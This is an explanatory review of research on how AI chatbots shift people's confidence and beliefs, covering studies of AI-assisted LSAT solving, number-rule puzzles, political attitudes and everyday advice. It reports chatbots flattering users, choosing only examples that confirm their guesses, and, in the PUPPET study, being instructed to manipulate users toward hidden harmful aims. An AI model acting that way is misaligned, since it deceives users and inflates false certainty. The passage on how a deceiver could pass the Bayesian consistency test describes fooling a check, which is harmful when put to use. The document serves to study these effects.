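Metacognitive sensitivity is the degree to which a judge's confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. It can vary while overconfidence stays the same. The agreeing adviser leaves the judge 90% sure of every answer. Another adviser might leave the judge 94% sure of each of the 60 right answers and 84% sure of each of the 40 wrong ones. Mean confidence is still 90% and overconfidence still 30 points, but the judge's confidence now perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones.

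One way to measure this sensitivity is to compute the AUC for how well a judge's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. But this AUC tends to rise as the judge gets better at the task, because fewer of their right answers are lucky guesses.

Psychologists developed a measure called meta-d′ to correct for that. It is the d′ that the judge's confidence ratings would imply if the judge used all the evidence behind the answers when rating confidence. Researchers compare it with the judge's actual d′. If the two are equal, the judge's confidence is as informative as the answers allow. If meta-d′ is much lower, the judge has good enough evidence to answer the questions but uses it poorly when deciding how sure to be.

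An AI adviser complicates the comparison between d′ and meta-d′ because the judge's answers may rest partly on the adviser's evidence. A judge who copies an adviser with 75% accuracy has a d′ of about 1.35, but a meta-d′ of zero if the judge cannot tell which answers are wrong. A large gap between the two can therefore be a sign of copying. The absence of a gap doesn't rule out copying, since the judge could also copy the adviser's expressions of doubt.

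*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) measured both sensitivity and overconfidence. In Study 1, 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). On average, they solved 12.98 and afterwards estimated that they had solved 16.50. An earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI averaged 9.45, and ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65.

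Participants' confidence in an answer barely indicated whether it was right. Confidence averaged 82.5 out of 100 for right answers and 77.0 for wrong ones, and its AUC for distinguishing the two was 0.62. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Participants who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, though the correlation was weak (0.21).

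These results show overconfidence among people using AI, but not that AI caused it. Study 2 is more informative because it included a group without AI, and it promised participants a bonus for estimating their own scores accurately:

| | Problems solved | Participants' estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI (245 people) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

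AI improved performance by 3.6 problems, and participants' estimates of their own performance rose by about the same amount, so there was no confidence inflation by the definition above. People using AI do overestimate themselves by four points, as is often quoted, but so do people working alone.

The comparison is less favourable to AI when measured by the share of errors people were unaware of. People with AI made 6.69 errors and thought they had made 2.87, so they were unaware of 57% of them. People without AI made 10.29 and thought they had made 6.38, so they were unaware of 38%. Both groups missed about the same number of errors, but this was a larger share for people with AI because they made fewer.

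*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a synthesis of research on AI and self-assessment, offers a possible explanation. The quality of people's unaided work closely tracks their competence, but a novice using AI can produce work that looks like an expert's, so its appearance is a poor guide to how much the novice knows.

The same mechanism might explain another finding by Fernandes and colleagues. In the Dunning-Kruger effect, the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most. The researchers attribute part of this effect, in their statistical model, to low performers knowing less about their own skill. In Study 1, that part disappeared when participants used AI. The lowest-scoring group still overestimated its score by 4.5 problems and the highest-scoring group by 1.7, but this pattern may result from a general tendency to guess high combined with the maximum score of 20.

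### How agreement creates certainty

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths derive how examples chosen to fit a user's hypothesis can create certainty.

The user has seen some data, d₀, and assigns each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). The user tells the chatbot one hypothesis, h*, which the model treats as a random draw from these beliefs. The chatbot replies with a new example, d₁, and the user applies Bayes' rule:

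p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses, h′, and gives the overall probability that the user assigns to seeing d₁.

If the chatbot draws its examples from the real world, the hypothesis that best predicts them gains probability over time, and the user approaches the truth. A sycophantic chatbot draws them from p(d | h*), the examples that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were right. Across many users with the same beliefs, the share who see a given example is then:

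Σ p(d₁ | h*) p(h* | d₀)

This sum is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel when we average the updated beliefs over all users and examples. This leaves p(h | d₀), so the average belief after the conversation equals the average belief before it.

Suppose 100 users each give rule A a probability of 60% and rule B 40%, and 60 of them name A while 40 name B. Rule A produces red examples 80% of the time and blue ones 20% of the time, and rule B does the reverse. The chatbot draws one example for each user from the rule that user named.

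Of the users who named A, 48 see red and 12 see blue. Of those who named B, 8 see red and 32 see blue. A red example raises belief in A from 60% to 86%, and a blue one lowers it to 27%. Since 56 users see red and 44 see blue, the average belief in A is still 60%.

Within each group, however, people became more confident in the rule they named. Those who named A gave it 74% on average, up from 60%, and those who named B gave it 61%, up from 40%. If B is the true rule, examples drawn from the world would have raised the average belief in B across both groups from 40% to 61%, but the sycophantic chatbot left it at 40%. A user who keeps the same hypothesis while the chatbot keeps sampling from it will approach certainty, whether the hypothesis is true or false.

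The result about the average depends on the assumption that users name hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. If all 100 named the rule they found more likely, they would all name A, and the average belief in A would rise to 74%. The population would then move toward the more popular guess, which might be right or wrong. The conclusion about individual certainty doesn't depend on this assumption.

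### Guessing a rule with an agreeable chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested the theory on 557 people with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out its rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. A natural first guess, such as "even numbers that go up by two", is too narrow.

After each guess, participants rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then gave another sequence. There were three rounds, and the chatbot's instructions differed between groups:

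| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence, round 1 to round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default behaviour, with no instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Someone who guessed "increases by two" might see 8-10-12 in the group whose sequences fit the guess and 2-8-14 in the group whose sequences contradicted it. Both sequences obey the true rule, so the chatbot could mislead people without showing them a false example.

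In a fifth group, the chatbot enthusiastically validated participants' thinking but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. Praise apparently harmed discovery no more than the default chatbot's choice of examples did.

The default chatbot's 5.4-point increase in confidence is weak evidence of inflation on its own. If nobody had guessed the rule in round 1, accuracy in that group rose by 5.9 points, enough to justify the increase. The comparison with random sequences is much stronger evidence. Average confidence in the random-sequence group fell by 56.8 points on a 100-point scale, so it must have started at 56.8 or higher and ended at 43.2 or lower. Since 29.5% of that group were correct, they ended up overconfident by at most about 14 points. If people using the default chatbot started out equally confident, they finished at 62 or higher with only 5.9%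 correct, so they were overconfident by at least 56 points.

The large fall in confidence was therefore good for the group as a whole. A sequence such as 12-4-30 disproves "increases by two", and someone whose rule has just failed should lose confidence, even if they haven't found a better one. Treating lower confidence as a bad outcome would rank the most useful chatbot last. Some people may still have lost too much confidence, particularly those who had found the rule but no longer trusted their guesses.

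Unequal dropout could have biased these results. Final confidence ratings were missing for 16.1% of the group given random sequences but only 1.8% of the group given fitting ones. People may have quit because their guesses kept failing, which would leave a more persistent group behind. But even if everyone with a missing rating had kept their initial confidence, average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points. If 16.1% of the random-sequence group had also given no final guess, and none of them would have found the rule, the discovery rate would still have been about 25%.

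The comparison between random sequences and the default chatbot was exploratory. One planned comparison, between fitting and contradicting sequences, showed no significant difference in how often people found the rule (p = .143) but a large and clear difference in confidence. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with fitting sequences and fell by 15.8 with contradicting ones. So few people found the rule in either group that differences in who remained wrong can't explain that gap.

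The claim that the default chatbot was equivalent to one told to confirm guesses is also weaker than it sounds for discovery rates. The researchers counted two rates as equivalent if they differed by less than 11.9 percentage points, and both rates were below 11.9%.

### When agreement is good evidence

Two doctors who examine a patient separately and reach the same diagnosis both have good reason to become more confident. Someone who becomes more confident because an adviser's view looks like independent support is also responding sensibly, so it may seem unfair to say that the adviser inflated their confidence.

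How much an adviser's agreement should raise a judge's confidence depends on whether the adviser reached the answer independently. Suppose a judge is 60% sure of an answer, and an adviser who is right 75% of the time independently gives the same one. The judge's odds of being right rise from 1.5 to 4.5, a probability of 82%. Over many such cases, 82% of the answers they agree on would be right, so a judge who became 82% confident would be well calibrated, with no inflation. If the adviser instead agrees with whatever the judge thinks, only 60% of those answers would be right, so the agreement doesn't justify any increase in confidence.

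One conversation may not give the judge enough information to tell these advisers apart. That is a good reason not to blame the judge, but the judge's confidence is still 22 points too high. Confidence inflation measures the adviser's effect on the match between confidence and accuracy, not the judge's gullibility. Batista and Griffiths similarly note that their account requires no bias on the user's part. *The echo chamber in your pocket*, a United Nations University article, describes a related model in which even a perfectly rational user spirals into false certainty when a chatbot affirms bolder and bolder versions of an idea.

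Repeated conversations give the judge more evidence about whether the adviser is independent. An independent adviser with 75% accuracy would agree with a judge who is right 60% of the time on only 55% of questions (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25). The chance of it agreeing ten times in a row is about 1 in 400. Experimenters could tell some participants how the adviser chooses its answers. If their confidence rises less than that of people who weren't told, the others' extra confidence came from mistaking the adviser's repetition of their answers for independent agreement.

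### Attitudes, certainty and self-image

Political conversations are closer to everyday use than number puzzles, but confidence is harder to judge when the question has no correct answer. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which participants discussed gun control with GPT-4o. One version of the chatbot validated their views, another questioned them, and a third had no special instructions. A control group talked to the chatbot about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

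Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that a validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while a disagreeable one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. A chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity.

The outcomes differ in whether a ground truth exists:

- Extremity is the strength of a person's support or opposition. No correct level of support for gun control exists to compare it with.
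- Certainty about such an attitude also has no matching accuracy. Someone may become more certain because they have clarified their own values or because they heard only one side.
- Participants also rated themselves on traits such as intelligence and empathy, and rated themselves more favourably after talking to the validating chatbot. These traits are facts about a person, even if they are hard to measure.

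The self-ratings are the best evidence of overconfidence in the strict sense. A short chat about gun control doesn't make people more intelligent, and random assignment should make the groups about equally intelligent, so a difference in their average self-ratings doesn't reflect a difference in actual intelligence. People tend to rate themselves above average even without encouragement, so the increase probably didn't correct excessive modesty.

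The third experiment separated validation from evidence by having some chatbots give facts and others only agree or disagree. According to Iyer, the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots had different effects on extremity only when they gave facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drove the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation drove people's enjoyment. This fits the number puzzle, where the choice of examples seemed to matter more than praise. A chatbot could therefore become less flattering and still be just as likely to inflate certainty.

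Ordinary chatbots may also provide enough useful information to outweigh their bias. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as dividing money between investments or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made the decision without AI, after talking to a typical chatbot, or after talking to one told to help them feel confident in their leaning.

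About 62% of the considerations the typical chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet conversations with it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. In an earlier survey of 249 researchers, 82% expected the opposite. On tasks with a correct answer, errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations and certainty rose by 0.14.

Those last two numbers can't be compared directly because one is in standard deviations of error and the other in standard deviations of certainty, so the results don't show whether the extra certainty was fully justified. The comparison between chatbots is clearer. The more sycophantic one raised certainty by more but reduced errors by less, although the difference in errors wasn't always significant. Some of the additional certainty must therefore have come from something other than better answers.

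### Why approval cannot replace accuracy

Developers often ask users whether they found a chatbot helpful or trustworthy, because these ratings are easy to collect and don't require an answer key. Sycophancy can make the ratings misleading. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people considered validating chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased, although the researchers had instructed the former to side with the user and the latter to side against them.

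*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with personal conflicts. Iyer, summarising the preprint, reports that people who received sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those responses as more trustworthy and of higher quality. One experiment used scenarios in which most human readers had judged the user to be in the wrong. That consensus is an imperfect substitute for ground truth, but it is some evidence that people became more convinced they were right, and rated the responses more highly, when they were in the wrong.

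*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compares approval and accuracy directly. The study gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. The objective version was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, two versions were sycophantic to different degrees, and the baseline had no special instructions. All four answered 53% to 54% of neutral exam questions correctly, but their accuracy diverged when a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer. The table shows accuracy under this pressure and some of the average ratings, out of 5, from 200 people who each discussed policy questions with one of the versions.

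| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 3.66 | 3.76 | 3.73 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | – | 4.41 | 4.26 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 4.47 | – | – |

The objective version received significantly lower ratings for respect and satisfaction than any other version, and lower ratings for trust than the baseline. None of the three ratings differed significantly between the baseline and either sycophantic version. Someone choosing a model by these ratings would have rejected the most accurate one and had no good reason to prefer a model that was right 60% of the time under pressure to one that was right 9%.

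Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the baseline. The topics were matters of opinion, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, so these falls can't be judged good or bad. The evidence for a difference across all four versions was borderline after correction for multiple tests (p = .056).

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so they did not show that people prefer wrong answers. Their instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so participants may have disliked the way it disagreed. A second study, in which 198 people received feedback on emails, found no significant difference in the quality of the final drafts.

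Approval doesn't always favour the more sycophantic chatbot either. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful than the typical one on a five-point scale, and 0.03 points less enjoyable. Those differences are in the same direction as the difference in accuracy, but they are tiny. The relationship between approval and accuracy seems to depend on the task, on how the chatbot expresses disagreement, and on how sycophantic the chatbot it is compared with is. An evaluator would need to measure accuracy anyway to find out whether approval tracked it.

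## Measures that need no correct answer

Researchers can't score a person's accuracy on questions such as whether the US should tax wealth or whether to leave a stressful job. They can still assess an AI's influence on the person's answer by comparing that influence with the effect of careful deliberation. They can also test whether the influence persists after people learn what was false or hidden, or check whether people's beliefs changed as they would if people responded consistently to evidence.

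### Comparison with deliberation

*DeliberationBench* uses deliberative polls as its standard of good influence. In these polls, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then answer the survey again. Hewitt and colleagues used the results of four US polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 393 to 962 participants each. The polls covered 65 proposals in total, about taxes, benefits, voting, energy and chatbot behaviour.

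In the new experiment, each participant rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, discussed the topic for about ten minutes with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and rated the proposals again. The models had no instruction to persuade, only one not to reveal their name or maker. Ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on those about chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction, so they include some ordinary inconsistency between a person's two ratings.

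For each proposal, the researchers then compared the average change after a conversation with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively associated for both the political proposals (p = .02) and the chatbot proposals (p = .01). Among participants who had chatted about travel, the association was not significant (p = .46 and p = .26), but that group was only a third as large, so a real association would have been harder to detect.

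Treating this as evidence of good influence requires two premises. One is that deliberation moves people toward what they would conclude if they were better informed. Earlier studies found that participants in deliberative polls gain knowledge, and the format exposes them to arguments they would not have looked for. But the organisers choose the briefing materials and the experts, and a discussion group may pressure its members to conform. Hewitt and colleagues add that the ideal of deliberation is rooted in Western liberal democracy, and that poll results go out of date. They left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

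An AI could also do better than a poll. If it mentions an important fact that the briefing materials omitted, people may move in the opposite direction from the poll's participants, which would count against the AI on the benchmark. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend investigating large differences case by case and being especially concerned about those that benefit the company behind the model.

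The other premise is that influence with similar average effects is similarly good. A correlation is weak evidence for this because a constant push in one direction doesn't change it. Suppose deliberation changes support for four proposals by +2, +1, −1 and −2 points, and an AI changes it by +5, +4, +2 and +1. The correlation is perfect, although the AI raises support for two proposals that deliberation makes less popular. An AI that knew the poll results could also match them exactly by making up evidence. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar changes don't imply similar mechanisms, and they advise against training models to match the benchmark.

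Averages can also hide changes in individuals' views. In the original polls, participants' views moved closer together (the standard deviation fell by 0.13 points). After the AI conversations, the standard deviation rose by 0.11 points on the political proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot ones, though the difference from the travel group was not quite significant (p = .07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed after the conversations (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be responsible, but they did not test this.

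The three-adviser example shows why the spread of views is worth reporting. The agreeing adviser leaves the average rating at 0.5 but raises the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.4, so a benchmark based on averages would not detect its influence. The informing adviser also raises the standard deviation, to 0.3, so a wider spread is a reason to look more closely but does not prove flattery.

### Reversal after correction

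People who changed their minds because of a falsehood should change them back when they learn the truth, while people who changed their minds for good reasons should not. Researchers can express the result as a share:

reversal share = (belief after conversation − belief after correction) / (belief after conversation − prior)

A value of 0 means the correction had no effect, and 1 means belief returned to its starting point. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, the value works out to about 1.4 in Study 1 and 1.3 in Study 2 for participants who heard arguments for a theory, because their belief ended below where it began. In an extreme case from the paper, one participant's belief that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o argued for it, then fell to 10% after the debrief.

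Removing false evidence can't explain a reversal share above 1. The debrief was also persuasive, since it included a second AI conversation that rebutted the first. Some participants may also have taken the invented evidence as a sign that no real evidence existed.

This makes it impossible to say how much of the original influence disappeared. In Study 1, belief rose by 13.6 points and then fell by 19.2. If the original influence disappeared completely, the debrief must have lowered belief by a further 5.6 points. But conversations that argued against a theory from the start lowered belief by 12.1 points. If the debrief was as persuasive as those conversations, only 7.1 points of the fall came from undoing the original influence, and nearly half of that influence survived.

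A clean version would need to measure the effect of the correction on people whom nobody had misled. It could assign participants to four groups, as in this invented example:

| First conversation | Correction | Belief before | Belief after conversation | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | Yes | 55 | 68 | 50 |
| Manipulative | No | 55 | 68 | 68 |
| Unrelated | Yes | 55 | 55 | 48 |
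| Unrelated | No | 55 | 55 | 55 |

The correction lowers belief by 18 points among people who had the manipulative conversation and by 7 among those who did not. The 11-point difference is the reversal, 85% of the original 13-point rise. This calculation assumes the correction is equally persuasive in both groups, which may not hold because people at 68 have more room to drop. The uncorrected group would still need a debrief, but only after its final rating.

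The correction should identify the false statements without arguing against the conclusion they supported. Some participants should learn only which statements were false, and others only that the adviser had a hidden aim, so that researchers can tell which part of the correction worked. Another group should get the same warning about a hidden aim after talking to an honest adviser. If this group also abandons its new beliefs, the warning causes general distrust, and a reversal is not evidence of manipulation.

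Study 4 came close to including such a comparison, because the debunking groups also received the debrief. But any further criticism of the theory would have shifted their belief in the same direction as the first conversation, so their lower belief might have persisted either because it rested on good reasons or because the debrief reinforced it.

Corrections require researchers to know which of the AI's claims were false. In a study about a wealth tax, they would need to check the AI's statistics but not decide whether the tax is a good idea. The method works poorly when an adviser misleads with true statements, because there is nothing false to retract. Researchers would have to supply the missing context, which is a new argument and may itself persuade people.

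People who keep their new view after learning how the AI influenced them may still have been manipulated. They may forget which of their reasons came from the false statements, or they may have told friends about the view and not want to back down. A reversal doesn't prove manipulation either, because someone who learns that a salesperson wrote the chatbot's instructions may reject sound arguments along with bad ones.

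For questions of value, disclosing how the adviser chose its side is often more practical than correcting facts. In the three-adviser example, a judge who learns that the one-sided adviser always argues "true" should ignore its conclusions, and the 22 ratings it moved should return to 0.4 unless its arguments contained real evidence. If the judge learns that the agreeing adviser always agrees, the ratings should return to 0.6 and 0.4. If the judge learns that the informing adviser always argues for the truth, the judge should trust it more. A sensible judge would therefore respond differently to the informing adviser than to the other two, but real judges may not.

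### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, ran an experiment that could have tested disclosure in this way. In their data set, PUPPET, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as loneliness, investing and data privacy. Two of the six conditions had no hidden incentive. In the other four, the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics and a hidden incentive, which was either harmful, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot, or prosocial. In two of those four, the model also had a profile of the user's values and personality.

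Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. For example, people who asked whether to start investing rated the claim that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Harmful incentives roughly doubled the odds that someone would shift toward the harmful belief (odds ratio 2.01). If 40% would have shifted otherwise, this odds ratio raises the share to 57%, which is less than the doubled likelihood the paper describes.

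Even when a question has no correct answer, researchers can measure whether people's beliefs move in the direction the hidden incentive favors. But they still have to decide which belief is harmful. For example, one statement was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support, and a lonely person who comes to agree with it may be right.

At the end, the researchers revealed the incentive and asked participants whether it was morally wrong, but did not ask them to rate their beliefs again. Another rating would have provided a cleaner test than the conspiracy debrief, because learning that a chatbot was trying to sell investments gives people no new argument about whether investing is wise.

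Shen and colleagues also tested whether automated tools could replace belief ratings. They applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to the transcripts, which produced nine scores. Eight did not correlate significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and the ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, correlated at only 0.14. Akbulut and colleagues similarly found that counts of manipulative cues poorly predict changes of mind. However, Shen and colleagues measured movement in either direction, so someone who moved away from the AI's advice counted the same as someone who moved toward it.

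Four language models did better when they predicted a person's second rating from the transcript and the first rating. Their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. Part of this correlation may come from the first rating alone, since a person who starts at 95 has little room to rise. Real ratings changed by 15.7 points on average, so always predicting no change would give an average error of the same size. Without profiles of the participants, the four models were wrong by 14.3 to 16.6 points on average, and two of them did worse than the no-change forecast.

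### Consistency with Bayesian updating

A third approach asks whether people's beliefs moved as they would if everyone followed Bayes' rule. Call the prior p₀ and the belief after the conversation p₁. Before the conversation, the judge doesn't know what the adviser will say, so p₁ could take several values. A consistent judge's expected belief after the evidence must equal the prior:

E[p₁] = p₀

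If a judge who is 60% confident in a claim expected to be 70% confident on average after hearing the evidence, the judge would already have reason to be 70% confident. The judge's current confidence should therefore equal the average confidence they expect to have later. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Beliefs can still change, but the possible rises and falls must balance when weighted by how likely they are.

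A second condition follows from the first. Let movement be the squared change in belief, (p₁ − p₀)², and let uncertainty be p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Expanding the square gives:

expected movement = E[p₁²] − 2p₀E[p₁] + p₀²

Because E[p₁] = p₀, the middle term is −2p₀², which leaves E[p₁²] − p₀². The expected fall in uncertainty is:

p₀ − p₀² − E[p₁] + E[p₁²]

Here p₀ and E[p₁] cancel, again leaving E[p₁²] − p₀², so expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. A consistent judge who changes position a lot must, on average, also become more certain, and one who becomes more certain must have been able to move in either direction.

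The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this result into a test in 2021. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) explains the procedure. For each series of beliefs, researchers subtract the fall in uncertainty from the movement to get the excess movement. They then test whether the average excess movement differs from zero. They don't need to know what evidence people received or how strong it was.

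To apply the test to the three-adviser example, we need to know where each rating started as well as where it ended. For the informing adviser, we assume that two-thirds of the ratings that start at 0.6 move to 0.8 and one-third move to 0.2, while two-thirds of those that start at 0.4 move to 0.2 and one-third move to 0.8. From 0.6, the average result is ⅔ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.2 = 0.6, as the first condition requires. Movement is ⅔ × 0.04 + ⅓ × 0.16 = 0.08, which equals the fall in uncertainty from 0.24 to 0.16.

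For the one-sided adviser, 22 ratings go from 0.4 to 0.6 and none go back. The average movement is 0.22 × 0.2² = 0.0088, but uncertainty doesn't fall because it is 0.24 at both values. For the agreeing adviser, every rating moves by 0.3, so the average movement is 0.3² = 0.09, and uncertainty falls from 0.24 to 0.09.

| | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing adviser | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
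| One-sided adviser | 0.0088 | 0 | +0.0088 |
| Agreeing adviser | 0.09 | 0.15 | −0.06 |

The one-sided adviser moves the judge without making the judge more certain. The agreeing adviser makes the judge much more certain, but with too little movement for that gain in certainty. A consistent judge who starts at 0.6 and always ends at 0.9 or 0.1 would have to end at 0.1 in three cases out of eight, but the judge with the agreeing adviser never ends there.

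The result for the informing adviser depends on the assumed paths. These paths lead to the same final ratings as in the original example, but about seven ratings now cross to the wrong side of 0.5, which the example had ruled out for simplicity. If none cross to the wrong side, 40 of the 50 ratings of 0.6 rise to 0.8 and ten fall to 0.2. Their average is then 0.68 instead of 0.6, and excess movement is −0.016. The test has detected a real flaw in the judge's reasoning, which leans too far toward the side of the first impression. Of the claims that rose from 0.6 to 0.8, 75% are true, and of those that fell to 0.2, none are, so both final ratings are too high. Ratings that started at 0.4 end up too low by the same amounts. The reliability curve did not show this flaw because it pooled ratings that had started on different sides of 0.5. An honest adviser can therefore fail the test when the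 judge updates imperfectly.

### Where the Bayesian test fails

The test detects departures from rational updating, but it uses no information about which claims are true, so a deceiver can pass it by producing the right pattern of ratings. Suppose the same two-thirds of the 0.6 ratings rise to 0.8, but the deceiver makes sure these include all 20 false claims, and does the reverse with the ratings of 0.4. Movement and the fall in uncertainty are still both 0.08, while accuracy drops from 60% to 27%. A judge who trusts the wrong source can update consistently on every piece of evidence and still be deceived.

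Excess movement can also fail to detect sycophancy. In Batista and Griffiths's model, the chatbot selects examples to fit each user's guess, but the average belief across all users stays the same, so excess movement is zero. The bias appears only when researchers group users by the hypothesis they named.

The "expected" values in the test also can't be measured directly, because they average over everything the judge thinks the adviser might say. Researchers use the average over many cases instead, which is valid only if people's priors are right on average. Suppose a group assigns a 20% probability to each of several claims, all of them true, and honest evidence raises that to 80%. Movement is 0.36 and uncertainty stays at 0.16, so the test shows a large excess of movement. It can't distinguish correcting a widespread error from spreading one. Using many people but only one claim doesn't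 help, because everyone's evidence then tends to point the same way.

Theoretical work suggests the test is even weaker evidence of irrationality. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Molavi about people whose model of the world may be wrong. Given the distribution of their final beliefs, some such model makes them consistent with Bayesian updating as long as, on average, their final beliefs give no weight to a possibility they had completely ruled out. Almost any change of mind meets that condition. For example, someone who falls for a scam may have updated exactly as a Bayesian would under the false assumption that strangers rarely lie.

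The formula also fails to detect some kinds of influence. For any single case, excess movement simplifies to (1 − 2p₀)(p₁ − p₀), so a judge who starts at exactly 50% always contributes zero, whatever the adviser does. The test has little power among undecided people, such as those in the conspiracy experiments. It would also miss an adviser who raised every rating in the three-adviser example by 0.05, because the excess among ratings of 0.4 would cancel the shortfall among those of 0.6.

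Researchers should therefore also check the first condition directly. The one-sided adviser raises the judge's average rating from 0.50 to 0.544, which is a clear violation when the priors are known to be well calibrated. Researchers can also regress the change in belief on the prior. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which studies AI agents instead of people, treats a slope of zero as rational, a positive slope as entrenchment and a negative slope as over-reaction. The slope is +3 for the agreeing adviser and −0.44 for the one-sided one. Calling the negative slope over-reaction would be misleading here, because it arises only because the adviser raises low ratings and leaves high ones alone.

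### Beliefs recorded turn by turn

Most experiments collect two ratings per person, which is a short series for these tests. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, built a platform, PersuasionTrace, that also asks for a rating after each message from the AI. They published the data from 255 conversations, each with a different person. In the standard version, GPT-5 argued for four turns about a proposition such as "Social media are making people stupid." In another version, participants chose a decision of their own, such as whether to leave their job for a less stressful one.

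Ratings moved toward the AI's side significantly more than in a control group that discussed something else. The reported totals imply that this control group had only nine people, so it gives only a rough estimate of how much ratings move without persuasion. The turn-by-turn ratings show a pattern that a before-and-after comparison would miss. The researchers grouped 84 people by how their ratings changed over the conversation. Of these, 44 barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to the AI's side. The other 40 shifted a lot early on, then drifted partway back, ending about 44 points closer.

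If researchers can predict from people's early shifts in belief how they will later drift back, that would violate the first Bayesian condition, since a consistent judge's next change should not be predictable from the current belief. But the evidence here is weak, because people selected for large early shifts would also drift partway back through regression to the mean.

The way PersuasionTrace assigns positions creates a bigger problem for the test. The AI argued for the proposition when the participant started at 50 or below and against it otherwise, so any successful persuasion of people who started away from 50 counts as excess movement, however good the arguments. For example, a person who moves from 20 to 40 has an excess movement of 0.12, and so does one who moves from 80 to 60. Participants would be irrational to respond this way if they knew that the AI always opposed them, but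 they may not have known. Assigning the AI's side at random would solve this.

Many of the ratings are also not probabilities, because participants rated how much they agreed with propositions that are largely matters of opinion. Someone's agreement could still be a forecast of what they would think after more reflection. In that case the first condition applies, but the second does not, because p(1 − p) measures uncertainty only about something that is either true or false. PUPPET's ratings are similarly ambiguous, since its scale ran from "strongly disagree / definitely false" to "strongly agree / definitely true".

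More frequent ratings also add more noise. If each rating contains a random error with variance σ², the errors add 2σ² to the measured movement for every step between two ratings, but on average they don't change the measured fall in uncertainty. A typical error of 5 points adds 0.005 per step, more than half of the one-sided adviser's excess of 0.0088. A four-turn conversation with ratings before and after has five steps, so the error adds 0.025 in total.

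Noise distorts the regression too, because a rating that is too high by accident makes the next change look like a fall. The study of AI agents addresses this by using the previous rating as an instrument, so it relies only on the part of the current belief that the previous rating predicts. This requires at least three ratings in a row, which PersuasionTrace provides and most other experiments do not. However, asking so often may itself change the answers. Moore and colleagues warn that people may keep their ratings steady because they have just given one.

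Simulated participants would make such data much cheaper to collect, but they can give misleading results. Moore and colleagues tested six persuaders on language models simulating people. One "persuader" only repeated that the proposition was true or false. It ranked first or second with the two ordinary simulations but last with a third, which updated a network of related beliefs after each argument. GPT-5.4 rated the third simulation about as human-like as real participants (81 and 80 out of 100, respectively) and a plain language model lower (65). Still, because its designers built in Bayesian updating, the third simulation can't show whether people update that way.
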